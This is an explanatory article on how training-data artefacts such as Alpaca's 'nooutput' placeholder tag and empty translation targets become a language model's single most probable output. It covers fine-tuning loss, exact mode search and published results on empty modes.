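# Training-data artefacts that leak into language model outputs

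## Instruction data and the probability of an answer

The data used to train a language model as an assistant sometimes contains strings left over from how the data was made, and the model can learn to give such a string as its answer. In the clearest case, a tag that appeared in about one of every 1,900 training examples became the most probable answer to nearly one in twenty test prompts.

Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), reports that the string occurs 28 times in 52,000 examples and is the most probable answer for 46 of 1,000 prompts. To understand how such a rare string can rank so high, we need to know what "the most probable answer" means for a system that writes one fragment at a time.

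### Tokens, base models and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual size of that vocabulary as ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every entry and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, none of which is exactly zero. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position.

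A few vocabulary entries are special tokens reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a conversational turn or the end of an answer. Generation stops when the end-of-answer token is produced. That token has some probability at every position, including the first, so an empty output, consisting only of that token, is always possible. A placeholder tag, by contrast, is ordinary text written where content is missing, such as the word "nooutput" in angle brackets. The software that splits text into tokens treats it like any other text.

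Training on a very large body of general text first produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. To get the answer "Paris" reliably, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The answer in each pair is the target.

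A language model can also generate those pairs. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, examples from a set of 175 human-written pairs and had it generate 52,000 new instructions with answers, for less than $500. It then used them to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Data made this way can contain whatever the generating model and the scripts around it left in the answer field.

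SFT uses the same loss function as the earlier training, Lambert notes, except that developers usually mask out the prompt, so that only the target counts. For a prompt x and a target with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Each term depends on the probability the model gave to the token that comes next at one position in the target. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, 0.01 adds 4.6, and one in a million adds 13.8. The term grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. After every small batch of examples, the training procedure shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which pushes up the probability of each target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it.

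Because the penalty for near-zero probabilities is unbounded, training forces the model to keep some probability on everything in the data. Aboulalaâ also points out that no term in the loss refers to the world, so the loss cannot separate a true statement from a plausible one. Likewise, a token from a placeholder tag gets the same kind of upward push as a token from a well-written paragraph. If nothing in the prompts indicates which ones are paired with the tag, the model minimises its average loss by giving the tag a probability equal to its frequency in the data, about one in 1,900, for every prompt.

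SFT is now often the first of several stages, though Alpaca had no later stage. Lambert observes that models can recover from some noise in the instruction data when more training follows.

### The probability of a whole answer

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability. In the French capital example, an answer might have three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and the end-of-answer token. If the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the full stop 0.8 after "Paris", and the end token 0.9 after both, the whole answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, lowering the loss on a target is the same as raising the probability of the entire target, including the end token.

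Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the probability falls quickly with length. Aboulalaâ considers text in which the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at each step. A sequence of seven such tokens has a joint probability of about one in 270, ten about one in 2,900, and a hundred about one in 5 × 10³⁴. Even at 0.9 per token, which is very high for prose, a particular hundred-token answer has a probability of about one in 38,000.

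A long answer can still be quite probable if only one wording of it is acceptable, because each factor in its probability can stay close to one. The factors become small when there is a choice of wording, since equally good phrasings have to share the probability between them. An answer with ten two-way choices has 1,024 versions, and if all are equally likely, none can have a probability above one in 1,024. With thirty such choices, there are more than a billion versions. A request for a poem or a paragraph of advice offers far more than thirty choices, so a model that is almost certain to write a good reply may still give each individual good reply a negligible probability.

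### The mode and the typical answer

The mode is the complete answer to which a model gives the highest probability for a given prompt. When the prompt is open-ended, the model usually gives some other answer.

Yoshida explains the difference with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The run will contain about 60 heads, and the chance of a number between 50 and 70 is roughly 97%. But the most probable single sequence is 100 heads in a row, since heads is more likely on every flip. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is eleven million times smaller. Mixed results are still far more likely overall because so many sequences produce them. About 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, with a combined probability of about 8%.

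The same effect appears with fewer than a hundred flips. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence, or mode, is all heads, but it comes up only 0.08% of the time, while sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads come up more than 53% of the time.

Information theory calls the ordinary outcomes typical. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from it. An outcome is typical if its surprisal is close to the entropy. For 100 flips of the 60% coin, the entropy is about 97 bits, and a sequence with 60 heads also has a surprisal of about 97 bits. The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of about 74 bits, so it is too probable to be typical.

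Sentences can behave in the same way. Yoshida imagines a template with four slots, for a name, a verb, an adjective and a noun. Each slot is filled independently, with one common word that has a probability of 10% and 90 rare words that have 1% each. Most sentences (66%) have four rare words, but the mode, the single most probable sentence, has four common words and a probability of one in 10,000. Whether such a mode is bad depends on the purpose, since it would make fiction dull but might improve a manual.

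The mode is sometimes plainly better than a typical text. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a collection of 100-word stories in which one word in ten, at random, contains a spelling error. A typical story has about ten errors, but the mode has none, because at each word the correct spelling is more probable than any misspelling. The mode is only one string, so a strange mode is weak evidence of the quality of what a model ordinarily writes.

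Which strings a user gets to see depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text:

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss the mode, since the best first token may lead into territory where every continuation is weak.
- Beam search keeps several high-probability partial answers at each step and extends all of them. It usually comes closer to the mode than greedy decoding does, without any guarantee of finding it.
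- Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a string with a probability of one in 1,900 appears about once in 1,900 answers, mode or not.
- Temperature adjusts the draw. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one: values of T below one concentrate the draw on the leading tokens, and values above one spread it out.

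### Artefacts and contamination

An artefact is a string in the training data that reflects how someone made the data rather than what a good answer contains. Artefacts can look quite different from each other in a model's output.

Some artefacts, such as the placeholder tag from the opening or an empty target, make up the whole answer. Yoshida found that in the German–English portion of Europarl, a collection of translated debates from the European Parliament, about 0.39% of 1.9 million pairs match a real German text with an empty English one. Other targets end almost immediately. One German heading about aid to Iran after an earthquake has the English translation "(1)". A model can learn to end an answer in the wrong place just as it can learn a wrong word. Base models have artefacts of their own. When Yoshida searched for the modes of LLaMA 7B and blocked the empty output, 17.2% of the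 modes were "\end{code}", a piece of markup that closes a block of program code. The thesis does not trace that string to particular documents, though text containing code is the likely source.

Stray characters, such as leftover formatting or a symbol garbled by a faulty conversion, appear in otherwise sound answers. The text around them varies from answer to answer, so the relevant probability is that of the characters at the position where they tend to appear, not that of one fixed answer.

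Unfilled placeholders also appear within longer texts, as when a letter closes with "[your name]". These are harder to judge because the same string is a proper part of the target if the user asked for a template, but an artefact if the user asked for a finished letter.

Habits of phrasing are borderline cases of training-data artefacts. On July 31, 2023, Yoshida gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the prompt "Write a haiku" 20 times, and 17 of the poems contained "whispers". Of 20 sonnets about language processing from earlier that month, 18 began with "Upon". These repetitions don't make any single poem defective, and they are noticeable only across many answers. They may come from the way training rewards certain outputs, even when no training target contains a faulty string, which is a reason to consider them separately from tags and stray characters when looking for a cause.

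Contamination here means the presence of artefacts in training targets. Yoshida and colleagues use the word in much the same way, for a small amount of noise mixed into otherwise good text. Elsewhere in the field it more often means that test questions have leaked into the training data, and Lambert accordingly discusses it in a chapter on evaluation. The two problems are largely unrelated. Leaked questions inflate a model's test score, though they may be good text, while artefacts are bad text and do damage in ordinary use.

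A related phenomenon is verbatim recall, in which a model reproduces a long passage from its training data. It is the subject of copyright disputes. Yoshida reports that when Alpaca is asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its mode is the first 151 tokens of the preamble. The text is in the public domain, and reciting it is a reasonable answer to that prompt. Recall of this kind links a specific passage to a request that points to it, whereas the placeholder tag was the mode for dozens of different prompts, which did not have to resemble the training examples that contained it.

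An artefact can also rank high without the model having memorised its training set. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with a Spanish–English dataset that contains "Hola" only once, translated as "Hello". A well-trained model will still assign some probability to "Greetings" and "What's up?", because it has learned from other examples how translations vary. In the same way, it can learn how often an answer is a tag and apply that rate to prompts it has never seen.

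## The "nooutput" tag in the Alpaca dataset

Text-davinci-003, the model that generated Alpaca's training examples, produced the "nooutput" tag that became Alpaca's most probable answer to 46 prompts. Taori and colleagues had adapted self-instruct, a method in which a language model is given a few sample tasks and generates more like them. Their prompt and code are public, so we can trace how a stray placeholder got into the answers.

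### How text-davinci-003 wrote the examples

Each Alpaca example has three fields: an instruction, an input and an output. The instruction "Identify the odd one out" needs an input, such as a list of three apps, while "How did Julius Caesar die?" needs none. The output is the answer the model is trained to produce.

The examples were produced by the script *generate instruction*, from the Stanford group's GitHub account, tatsu-lab. For each request, the script picks three of the 175 human-written seed tasks at random and prints them, with their fields, below a list of requirements. The prompt ends with "4. Instruction:", and text-davinci-003 continues the numbered list from there, writing new tasks and their answers in a single stretch of text. The project's README, tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca*, lists generating 20 instructions at a time among the changes to self-instruct.

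Under the requirements, a task that needs no input, such as a question about the highest peak in the world, gets the word "noinput", in angle brackets, in its input field. The same rule appears in *alpaca inst gen*, another developer's collection of filled-in prompts, above seed tasks such as converting three feet to inches. The Stanford script also writes the "noinput" tag into any seed task whose input is blank, so the prompt for text-davinci-003 often included a worked example as well as the rule.

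The prompt's only requirement for the output field is an appropriate response of less than 100 words. The prompt also requires that a GPT language model be able to complete every task, and it rules out requests for pictures or sound. It does not call for a "nooutput" tag.

The word doesn't occur in the script either, which copies the outputs of the seed tasks unchanged. Unless one of the human-written answers contained the tag, which seems unlikely, text-davinci-003 generated it by analogy with "noinput". The analogy was an easy one, because in a task without an input, "noinput" comes directly above the output field. The script also sampled at temperature 1 without excluding improbable tokens, which let odd continuations into the data.

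The script then cleans up what text-davinci-003 wrote. If an input field consists of exactly the "noinput" tag, the script blanks it. It drops instructions that have three words or fewer, have more than 150 words, or start with "Write a program". It also uses a keyword list to remove instructions that mention things like images, drawing or video, and a similarity score to remove near-copies of earlier instructions.

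The script applies none of these checks to the output and only trims white space from its ends. An output could therefore be empty or consist only of a tag, and the finished dataset does contain empty outputs.

Applying the script's rule for inputs to outputs would not have fixed the problem. The rule would have replaced any output consisting only of the tag with an empty string, which trains the model to give empty answers. It would also have missed any output that starts with the tag and continues with other text.

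### What the count of 28 covers

In at least one example, the output continues after the "nooutput" tag. The instruction is "Render a 3D model of a house", the input is blank, and the output is the tag followed by "This type of instruction cannot be fulfilled by a GPT model." The task breaks the rule against visual output, but the script's keyword list doesn't include "render", "3D" or "model", so the example stayed in. The explanation is arguably an artefact too, because the instruction contains no mention of GPT, while the generation prompt describes the tasks as being for a GPT model.

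Other tasks that a text model can't carry out have different kinds of output. One task is to transcribe a recording, but the input is the phrase "Recording about the history of Waterloo" instead of audio. The output is a confident account of the battle. Another task is to design a logo for a website about recycling, and the output describes what the logo should look like. Training on these examples would teach a model to respond to impossible requests sometimes with the tag, sometimes with a description and sometimes with invented content.

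Yoshida's count of 28 doesn't separate targets that consist only of the tag from targets like the one about the house, and the difference matters for the result. (The thesis spells the tag with one "o" missing, and the later paper has the full word.)

Both kinds of target raise the probability that an answer starts with the tag, but they have opposite effects on whether it ends there. A target that stops after the tag raises the probability of the end-of-answer token, while the house example raises the probability of the word "This" at the expense of the end token. The string found as Alpaca's mode was the tag alone, so only the bare tags support it directly.

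Bare tags therefore make up at most one target in 1,900. If 14 of the 28 targets also contained an explanation after the tag, the rate would be about one in 3,700. Yoshida's wording suggests that the count covers every occurrence of the tag. If so, the 28 include the house example, and at most 27 are bare.

### How exact search finds the mode

Showing that the tag is the mode requires ruling out every other possible answer, including those Alpaca rarely or never gives. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a direct search through all outputs computationally infeasible. Even with a small vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are a trillion possible three-token strings.

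But a search can skip almost all of these strings and still be certain of the result. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of ways to generate text, notes that exact search is sometimes possible, and gives translation models as its example. Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne introduced the method for such models in 2019, and *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) sets it out as a short algorithm. It is a depth-first search, meaning that it follows one answer as far as is worthwhile before it backs up and tries another:

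1. Start with a blank answer and compute the probability of every possible first token. One of these is the end-of-answer token, so the probability of the empty output is available immediately and can serve as the first bar to beat.
2. Add a token, multiply the running probability by the probability of that token, and compute the probabilities for the next position.
3. If the answer is now complete and its probability is above the bar, record it and raise the bar to its probability.
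4. If a partial answer is no more probable than the bar, discard it together with everything that begins with it. Then go back to the last position that still has untried tokens.
5. When nothing above the bar is left to try, the recorded answer is the mode.

Yoshida illustrates the fourth step with a search that has already found a complete translation with a probability of 1/5,000. Suppose it now reaches a partial translation with a probability of 1/6,000. Further tokens can only lower that probability, so the search can drop the branch without checking its continuations.

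Two different partial answers of the same length can't both be the start of the same text, so the probabilities of all partial answers of one length add up to at most one. This means at most 5,000 of them can have a probability of 1/5,000 or higher. The search therefore has to extend at most 5,000 of the trillion three-token strings, and the same limit applies at ten tokens or a hundred. According to Yoshida, the 2022 work usually found the mode of a translation model after visiting fewer than a million partial answers.

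A bad answer with a fairly high probability makes the search easier, because it sets a high threshold early on for other answers to beat. Searching for the most probable answer of a fixed length is much slower, because short, probable answers no longer count and the threshold stays low. With a translation model, Yoshida could only do this for lengths of up to 12 tokens.

Memory was the main obstacle with larger models. Alpaca is more than 20 times the size of the translation and story models that Yoshida also searched, and its search paths often ran to hundreds of tokens. A model of this type stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. If the search keeps a full set of these results at every step of a path, doubling the path's length quadruples the memory needed.

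Yoshida and colleagues noticed that the search often followed a single path without branching. They therefore kept only the newest token's results at each step and rebuilt the full set when the search backtracked to a second branch. Memory use then grew in proportion to the length of an unbranched path, and a single graphics processor was enough.

### The modes of LLaMA, Alpaca and Guanaco

Yoshida and colleagues tested three seven-billion-parameter models: the base model LLaMA and two fine-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco. Guanaco had been trained on conversations with several turns. They randomly selected 1,000 prompts from databricks-dolly-15k, a public collection of instructions with reference answers, using only prompts that were shorter than 256 tokens and had no accompanying passage.

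The prompts for Alpaca and Guanaco used the format each model had been fine-tuned on. LLaMA has no such format, so its prompts used Alpaca's. Guanaco tends to continue with the next message instead of stopping, so the search also treated the marker that opens a new message as the end of an answer.

| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Average probability of the empty output | Other faults among the modes |
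|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 70.7% | 1 in 8,800 | All or part of the prompt repeated |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 | The "nooutput" tag, for 4.6% of prompts |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 | A phrase from the prompt |

The averages in the table are geometric means, so a few unusually high values can't dominate them. For Alpaca, 160 modes were empty and 46 were tags, so about a fifth of the 1,000 randomly chosen prompts had a mode with no content. The 4.6% share of tags could be off by a little over one percentage point in either direction by chance alone.

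One of the 46 prompts was "What is C++?", an ordinary question very different from a request to render a house, though it does allow many wordings of the answer. So the tag had spread well beyond the kind of task for which text-davinci-003 had used it.

The C++ question was one of ten that Yoshida drew at random from the prompts with a non-empty Alpaca mode, and he rated the other nine modes as high quality, which is a bit generous. The mode for a prompt requesting seven exotic fruits lists durian and mangosteen twice each. When asked for the first British instrumental to top the American charts, Alpaca gives a probability of about 15% to a sentence naming "Apache" by The Shadows, but the reference answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados. The first answer is clumsy and the second is wrong, but both are attempts to answer.

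The modes also differ widely in probability. For a question about the best barbecue place in Austin, the mode is a sentence recommending Franklin Barbecue, with a probability of about 16%. For a question about the effects of listening to music attentively, the mode is a sensible sentence with a probability of about one in 12,000. A fixed string therefore needs far less probability to be the mode for the second question than for the first.

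The empty modes of Alpaca and Guanaco follow the same pattern, occurring mostly on open-ended prompts, such as a request for date-night ideas or a question about how to start explaining mathematics to children. Yoshida and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and averaged their log-probabilities to estimate roughly how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. In both models, empty modes appeared only where the spread was above a certain level.

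The mode was also empty more often for prompts with longer reference answers, even though the probability of the empty output did not increase. Only Alpaca, of the three models, showed a clear trend in that probability, which changed by a factor of about three.

LLaMA had empty modes even for prompts with a narrow range of likely answers. This may not be an error, because LLaMA learned from web text, where a document can end after a line that looks like a question. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the lower rates of empty modes in Alpaca and Guanaco to fine-tuning data that always contained a full response. This fits the average probability of an empty output, which is six times lower in Alpaca than in LLaMA and 46 times lower in Guanaco. Alpaca's data is a slight exception, though, because it includes some zero-length outputs.

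There is less evidence on repeated prompts. In random samples of ten non-empty modes from each model, two of Guanaco's were just phrases from the prompt. Its mode for "How should I learn guitar?" was "guitar". Four of LLaMA's ten repeated some or all of the prompt, including a long message about keeping the cats away from a new puppy.

Yoshida and colleagues write that Guanaco's mode is "often" part of the prompt, but according to the thesis, the frequency of this fault is hard to measure. Many of the Dolly prompts ask the model to choose between options, so a correct answer has to repeat some of the prompt's words. For example, LLaMA's mode for "Which is a species of fish? Goat or Goatfish" was the correct answer, "Goatfish".

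In the smaller models that Yoshida searched, there was largely a good answer behind the empty output. The mode of a Chinese–English translation model was empty for 57.7% of 2,002 sentences, and the mode of a small story-writing model was empty for 28.7% of 1,571 stories. When Yoshida required an answer of a suitable length, both models had sensible, grammatical modes.

Blocking the empty output often led LLaMA to produce the "\end{code}" command instead. Yoshida points out that blocking strings one at a time could take a long time, and that a blocked string might occasionally be the right answer.

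Alpaca and Guanaco both started from LLaMA, so the three models are not independent cases, and only Alpaca was trained on the tag. All three date from 2023 and are much smaller than the assistants people use now. Yoshida and colleagues did not have the hardware to search the largest public models of the time. They studied only models that write in English and warn that other models may behave differently. They argue that scale doesn't remove the problem, because LLaMA has empty modes, as the smaller models do. But the smaller models were translating sentences and finishing stories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

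The 46 prompts also don't show how often a user would have met the tag. In March 2023, five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Taori and colleagues report that Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. If Alpaca had produced the bare tag once in every 1,900 answers, the chance of it appearing in those 179 comparisons would have been about 9%.

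## Why a rare string can outrank every good answer

At a rate of one in 1,900, the "nooutput" tag would rarely turn up in a sampled answer. It can still be the most probable answer to a prompt if no single good answer is that common. Yoshida and colleagues build an argument on this with three premises:

- Good answers to an open-ended prompt share their probability among many different strings.
- An artefact that makes up a whole answer is the same string every time, so all of its probability falls on one answer.
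- A model that fits its training data well reproduces both the variety of the good answers and the frequency of the artefact.

If the premises hold, the artefact is the model's single most likely output for every prompt with enough good answers. Better training wouldn't change this, because the artefact is also the most common single answer in the population the training data came from.

Yoshida and colleagues call a bad output of this kind a low-entropy distractor, since it has little or no variety for a given prompt. Repeating the user's question word for word is an example, because the output changes with the question but each question can be repeated in only one way. A distractor doesn't have to be an error in the data. Yoshida points out that chat models often refuse requests in standard wording, so a refusal could be the mode even if the model gives refusing a probability of only 1%.

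Yoshida gives the example of a television viewer trying to predict the next frame, when one frame in 1,000 drops out and leaves the screen black. If more than 1,000 real frames could come next, all equally likely, the black screen is more probable than any of them. A viewer who names the most likely frame will predict a black screen every time, despite knowing the exact odds.

### How rare the artefact can be

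Suppose a prompt has N good answers, all equally likely, and M bad ones, also equally likely. A fraction ε of the training targets for such prompts are bad. Each good answer then has a probability of (1 − ε)/N, and each bad answer has ε/M. A bad answer is the mode when

ε/M > (1 − ε)/N

Multiplying both sides by N × M gives εN > M − εM. Moving the ε terms to one side gives ε(N + M) > M, and therefore

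ε > M/(N + M) = 1/(1 + N/M)

Yoshida and colleagues work through two cases, both with ten bad answers. A short sentence with a subject, a verb and an object might have 20 good translations. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 2), or one third, where each of the 30 strings has a probability of 1/30. (The paper's appendix gives N as 10 here, a misprint, since it would make the threshold one half.) Few datasets are that noisy, so very short translations are fairly safe.

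The abstract of a scientific paper, the other case, might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, which lowers the threshold to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If even one target in a trillion were bad, each of the ten bad strings would have a probability of 10⁻¹³, about 10¹⁷ times that of any particular abstract. But someone sampling from the model would see a bad string only once in a trillion tries.

The threshold falls this fast because each extra two-way choice of wording doubles N and roughly halves the rate an artefact needs. Variety among the bad answers makes it harder for any one of them to rank first. If the 28 tags in Alpaca's data had been 28 different strings, each would have had a rate of one in 52,000, and none would have become the mode unless there were about 52,000 equally likely good answers. Spelling mistakes are far more common than placeholder tags, but they take so many forms that no single misspelt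 answer has much probability.

In practice, some good answers are more likely than others, so an artefact must be more likely than the most likely good answer to outrank them all. For 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an artefact with a probability of 10⁻²⁵ would be more likely than any particular sequence with 60 heads, but less likely than 100 heads in a row. Yoshida therefore claims only that if an artefact is more probable than a typical good answer, the mode is either bad or untypical.

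For a real prompt, N is best taken as one divided by the probability of the most likely good answer. The question about barbecue in Austin has many acceptable replies, but its N is only about six because Alpaca gives one sentence a probability of 16%.

### The tag's base rate and its actual probability

The tag's base rate in Alpaca's data is 28/52,000, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, which has a natural logarithm of about −7.5 and a surprisal of 10.9 bits. With one bad string (M = 1), the formula gives a crossover at about 1,860 equally likely good answers. Eleven two-way choices of wording produce 2,048 variants, so even an answer of a sentence or two can have enough variants to pass the crossover.

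But if the tag had kept this probability on every prompt, it would have been the mode far more than 46 times in 1,000. Yoshida and colleagues list the log-probabilities of ten randomly chosen Alpaca modes, nine of which are real answers. Four of the nine, including the answers about jazz albums for beginners and what to do when bored, have log-probabilities between −9.4 and −9.9, which means probabilities between one in 12,000 and one in 19,000. A tag at its base rate would have been more probable than any of these four, so on those prompts its probability must have been at least six to ten times lower than the base rate.

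The tag's probability was low even when it was the most likely single output (the mode). For the prompt "What is C++?", its log-probability was −10.47, or about one in 35,000, which is one-nineteenth of the base rate. It was still the mode because every specific wording of an explanation of C++ was even less likely.

Counting the C++ prompt, half of the ten listed modes are less probable than the tag's base rate. If the tag's probability were constant, it would have been the mode for roughly half of the prompts with non-empty modes. It would probably have replaced most of the empty modes too, since the empty output had an average probability of only one in 56,000. Ten modes are a small sample, but the actual share of 4.6% is so much lower that it is fairly safe to conclude the tag's probability is not constant.

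Alpaca had probably learned which prompts the tag tends to follow. Training lowers the loss by making the tag less probable after ordinary questions and more probable after requests like the one to render a house. If Alpaca also matches the tag's overall rate on its own training prompts, the tag must be much more probable than one in 1,900 on some of them. Incomplete learning of such a rare string could also contribute, as could differences between Alpaca's training prompts and the Dolly prompts used in the search. Measuring the tag's probability on tasks that a text model can't carry out would help separate these causes.

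So the ε in the formula is the artefact's rate for prompts like the current one, which can differ greatly from its share of the dataset. For the tag to outrank every good answer to the C++ question, those answers needed about 15 bits of variety instead of 10.9, which is only about four more two-way choices.

### Empty outputs in translation

In translation, the empty output is like the tag in Alpaca, a fixed string that is always available. It also has a known source in the data, since about 7,400 pairs in Europarl have an empty English side, making the empty string the most common English "text" in the collection.

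Such pairs make up 0.39% of the data, or about 1 in 256, which corresponds to eight bits. If translating a sentence involves more than eight two-way choices, a model that fits this data will, on average, give the empty output a higher probability than any one good translation. The longest German text with an empty counterpart has 884 characters. Yoshida supposes, very conservatively, that its good translations run to 500 characters and contain just one two-way choice every 25 characters. Those 20 choices still produce about a million translations, so the empty output would have to have a probability below about one in a million to be less likely than a good translation.

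As with the tag, the rate for long sentences is probably lower than the overall rate. Half of the German texts with an empty counterpart are about 35 characters or shorter, so many may be headings or fragments. But a tenth of them, or about 740, are at least 122 characters long, and a long sentence has far more than eight choices.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, were the first to measure how often the empty output is the mode. They ran exact search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German neural machine translation (NMT) model. The mode was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Three models with other designs or sizes had empty modes for 47.7%, 41.2% and 25.8% of the sentences. The model with the best translations had the lowest figure, so better modelling may well help, but about a quarter of its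 modes were still empty.

Yoshida and colleagues replicated the result with their Chinese–English model (57.7%) and found that longer inputs had empty modes more often, even though the probability of the empty output fell from roughly one in 10,000 to nine in 100,000. An output can become less probable and still be the mode more often if the alternatives lose probability faster, and each good translation loses half its probability with every additional two-way choice.

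For one short Chinese sentence, the most probable output is "Now I'm your family.", with a probability of about 8%, which is higher than an empty output could reach. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty output has a probability of one in 2,700, compared with one in 15,000 for the most probable twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

Yoshida derives a general condition from a toy language whose texts are strings of the letters a and b. Let p₀ be the probability that a text is empty and p_ℓ the probability that it has ℓ letters, with all texts of the same length equally likely. There are 2^ℓ texts of length ℓ, so each has probability p_ℓ/2^ℓ. The empty text is the most probable single text (the mode) if p_ℓ/p₀ is below 2^ℓ for every ℓ ≥ 1. For example, if one text in 1,000 is empty and all the others have 20 letters, each 20-letter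 text has a probability of about one in a million, a thousandth of the empty text's.

Stahlberg and Byrne instead attribute their result to an inherent bias towards short translations. When they excluded all translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the remaining modes were still too short. In translation, this bias is hard to separate from the effect of variety, because longer sentences usually have more good translations.

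Alpaca's most likely response to a request to recite the Declaration of Independence is 151 tokens long, but its most likely response to a request for "a brief paragraph" on the benefits of attending Arizona State University is empty. A simple bias towards short answers would have affected the recitation more, since a brief paragraph could easily be shorter than 151 tokens. The difference is that the Declaration has one correct wording, while the paragraph could be worded in a vast number of ways.

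### Whether the model is at fault

Stahlberg and Byrne call the empty modes a "serious" model error. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, defines a model error as the model giving a higher probability to a worse translation, and a search error as the decoder failing to find the most probable translation. By these definitions, an empty mode is a model error no matter what the training data contained.

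Yoshida uses "error" to mean a departure from the distribution that the data came from. If 0.39% of the targets are empty, a model that gives the empty output a probability of 0.39% has made an error in the survey's sense but not in Yoshida's. The dispute is therefore partly about the definition of "error" and partly about whether the bad string is more probable in the model than in the data.

A bad mode (the single most probable output) doesn't show that a model has learned its data poorly, because a perfect model of contaminated data has a bad mode too. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also argues against judging a translation model by its mode alone, and proposes examining a larger set of top-ranked translations along with random samples.

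In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* ("MAP decoding" means choosing the mode), Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for each input. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples matched human translations reasonably well in length, word choice and word order. Beam search outputs matched less well and were usually too short.

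These results support the premise that a model reproduces the statistics of its data, at least for common features. They are much weaker evidence that it does so for a single string with a probability of one in 10,000, which is the case the argument depends on.

The samples give a rough idea of how often empty outputs occur. Depending on the language pair, between 7.2% and 29.1% of the held-out inputs produced an empty output at least once in 1,000 samples. Those inputs produced 1.2 empty outputs on average. If the probability were the same for every input, it would be between about one in 13,000 and one in 2,900 per sample. An empty output could therefore be the mode for many inputs while rarely appearing in a sample.

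Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most likely translations have so little probability that the mode, the single most likely one, is "essentially arbitrary". For 37% of the held-out English sentences, no two of the 1,000 sampled German translations were the same. They see a bad mode as a reason to stop choosing translations by probability alone, and think it reveals little about the model or its training.

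Yoshida agrees that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution, but disagrees about why the modes are bad. A low probability doesn't make an answer poor. Alpaca's mode for the question about listening to music was improbable but sensible, and the translation and story models' modes of a suitable length were sensible too. The pattern also isn't "arbitrary", because the same tag was the mode 46 times, and the empty output was the mode for half of the sentences in some translation tests. If the mode were a matter of chance among thousands of nearly equal candidates, it would vary from prompt to prompt.

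### Empty modes without empty targets

The result hardest to reconcile with the distractor argument comes from Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. They removed every pair with an empty side from 4.5 million English–German training pairs, so no training target was empty. When they translated 200 test sentences in each direction with a very wide beam search, about 52% of the outputs were still empty.

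Shi and colleagues blame two features of the training method. One is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than full probability and spread the rest over the vocabulary. This hardly changes the probability of the empty output, but it lowers the probability of a full translation a little at every token.

Without smoothing, a 20-word translation from German typically has a log-probability of about −8.0, and the empty output has about −8.9. With smoothing, the figures are about −10.2 and −9.4, so smoothing is enough to make the empty output more probable. But more than 40% of the outputs were still empty with smoothing turned off, so smoothing is only a small part of the explanation.

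The other feature is that every target ends with the same token. At each position, a model scores every token by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers stored for that token. The end-of-answer token has the same list at all positions, and training makes it a good match wherever sentences tend to end. Some of that match carries over to the first position, even if no target ends there. In the German-to-English model, the end-of-answer token had a probability of about one in 12,000 at the first position, compared with one in 47 million for the least likely token in the vocabulary.

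Shi and colleagues tested this by giving each target length its own end token, 512 in all. They also trained models on pairs whose target length was common for the length of the source sentence, keeping the most frequent 75% or 50% of lengths. For translation from English to German, the results were:

| Training set-up | Probability of an immediate end token | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One end token, label smoothing | 1 in 16,000 | 52.5% |
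| One end token, no smoothing | 1 in 13,000 | 42.5% |
| The same, with the commonest 75% of lengths | 1 in 92,000 | 20.0% |
| The same, with the commonest 50% of lengths | 1 in 570,000 | 1.0% |
| Separate end tokens, label smoothing | 1 in 720 million | 2.0% |

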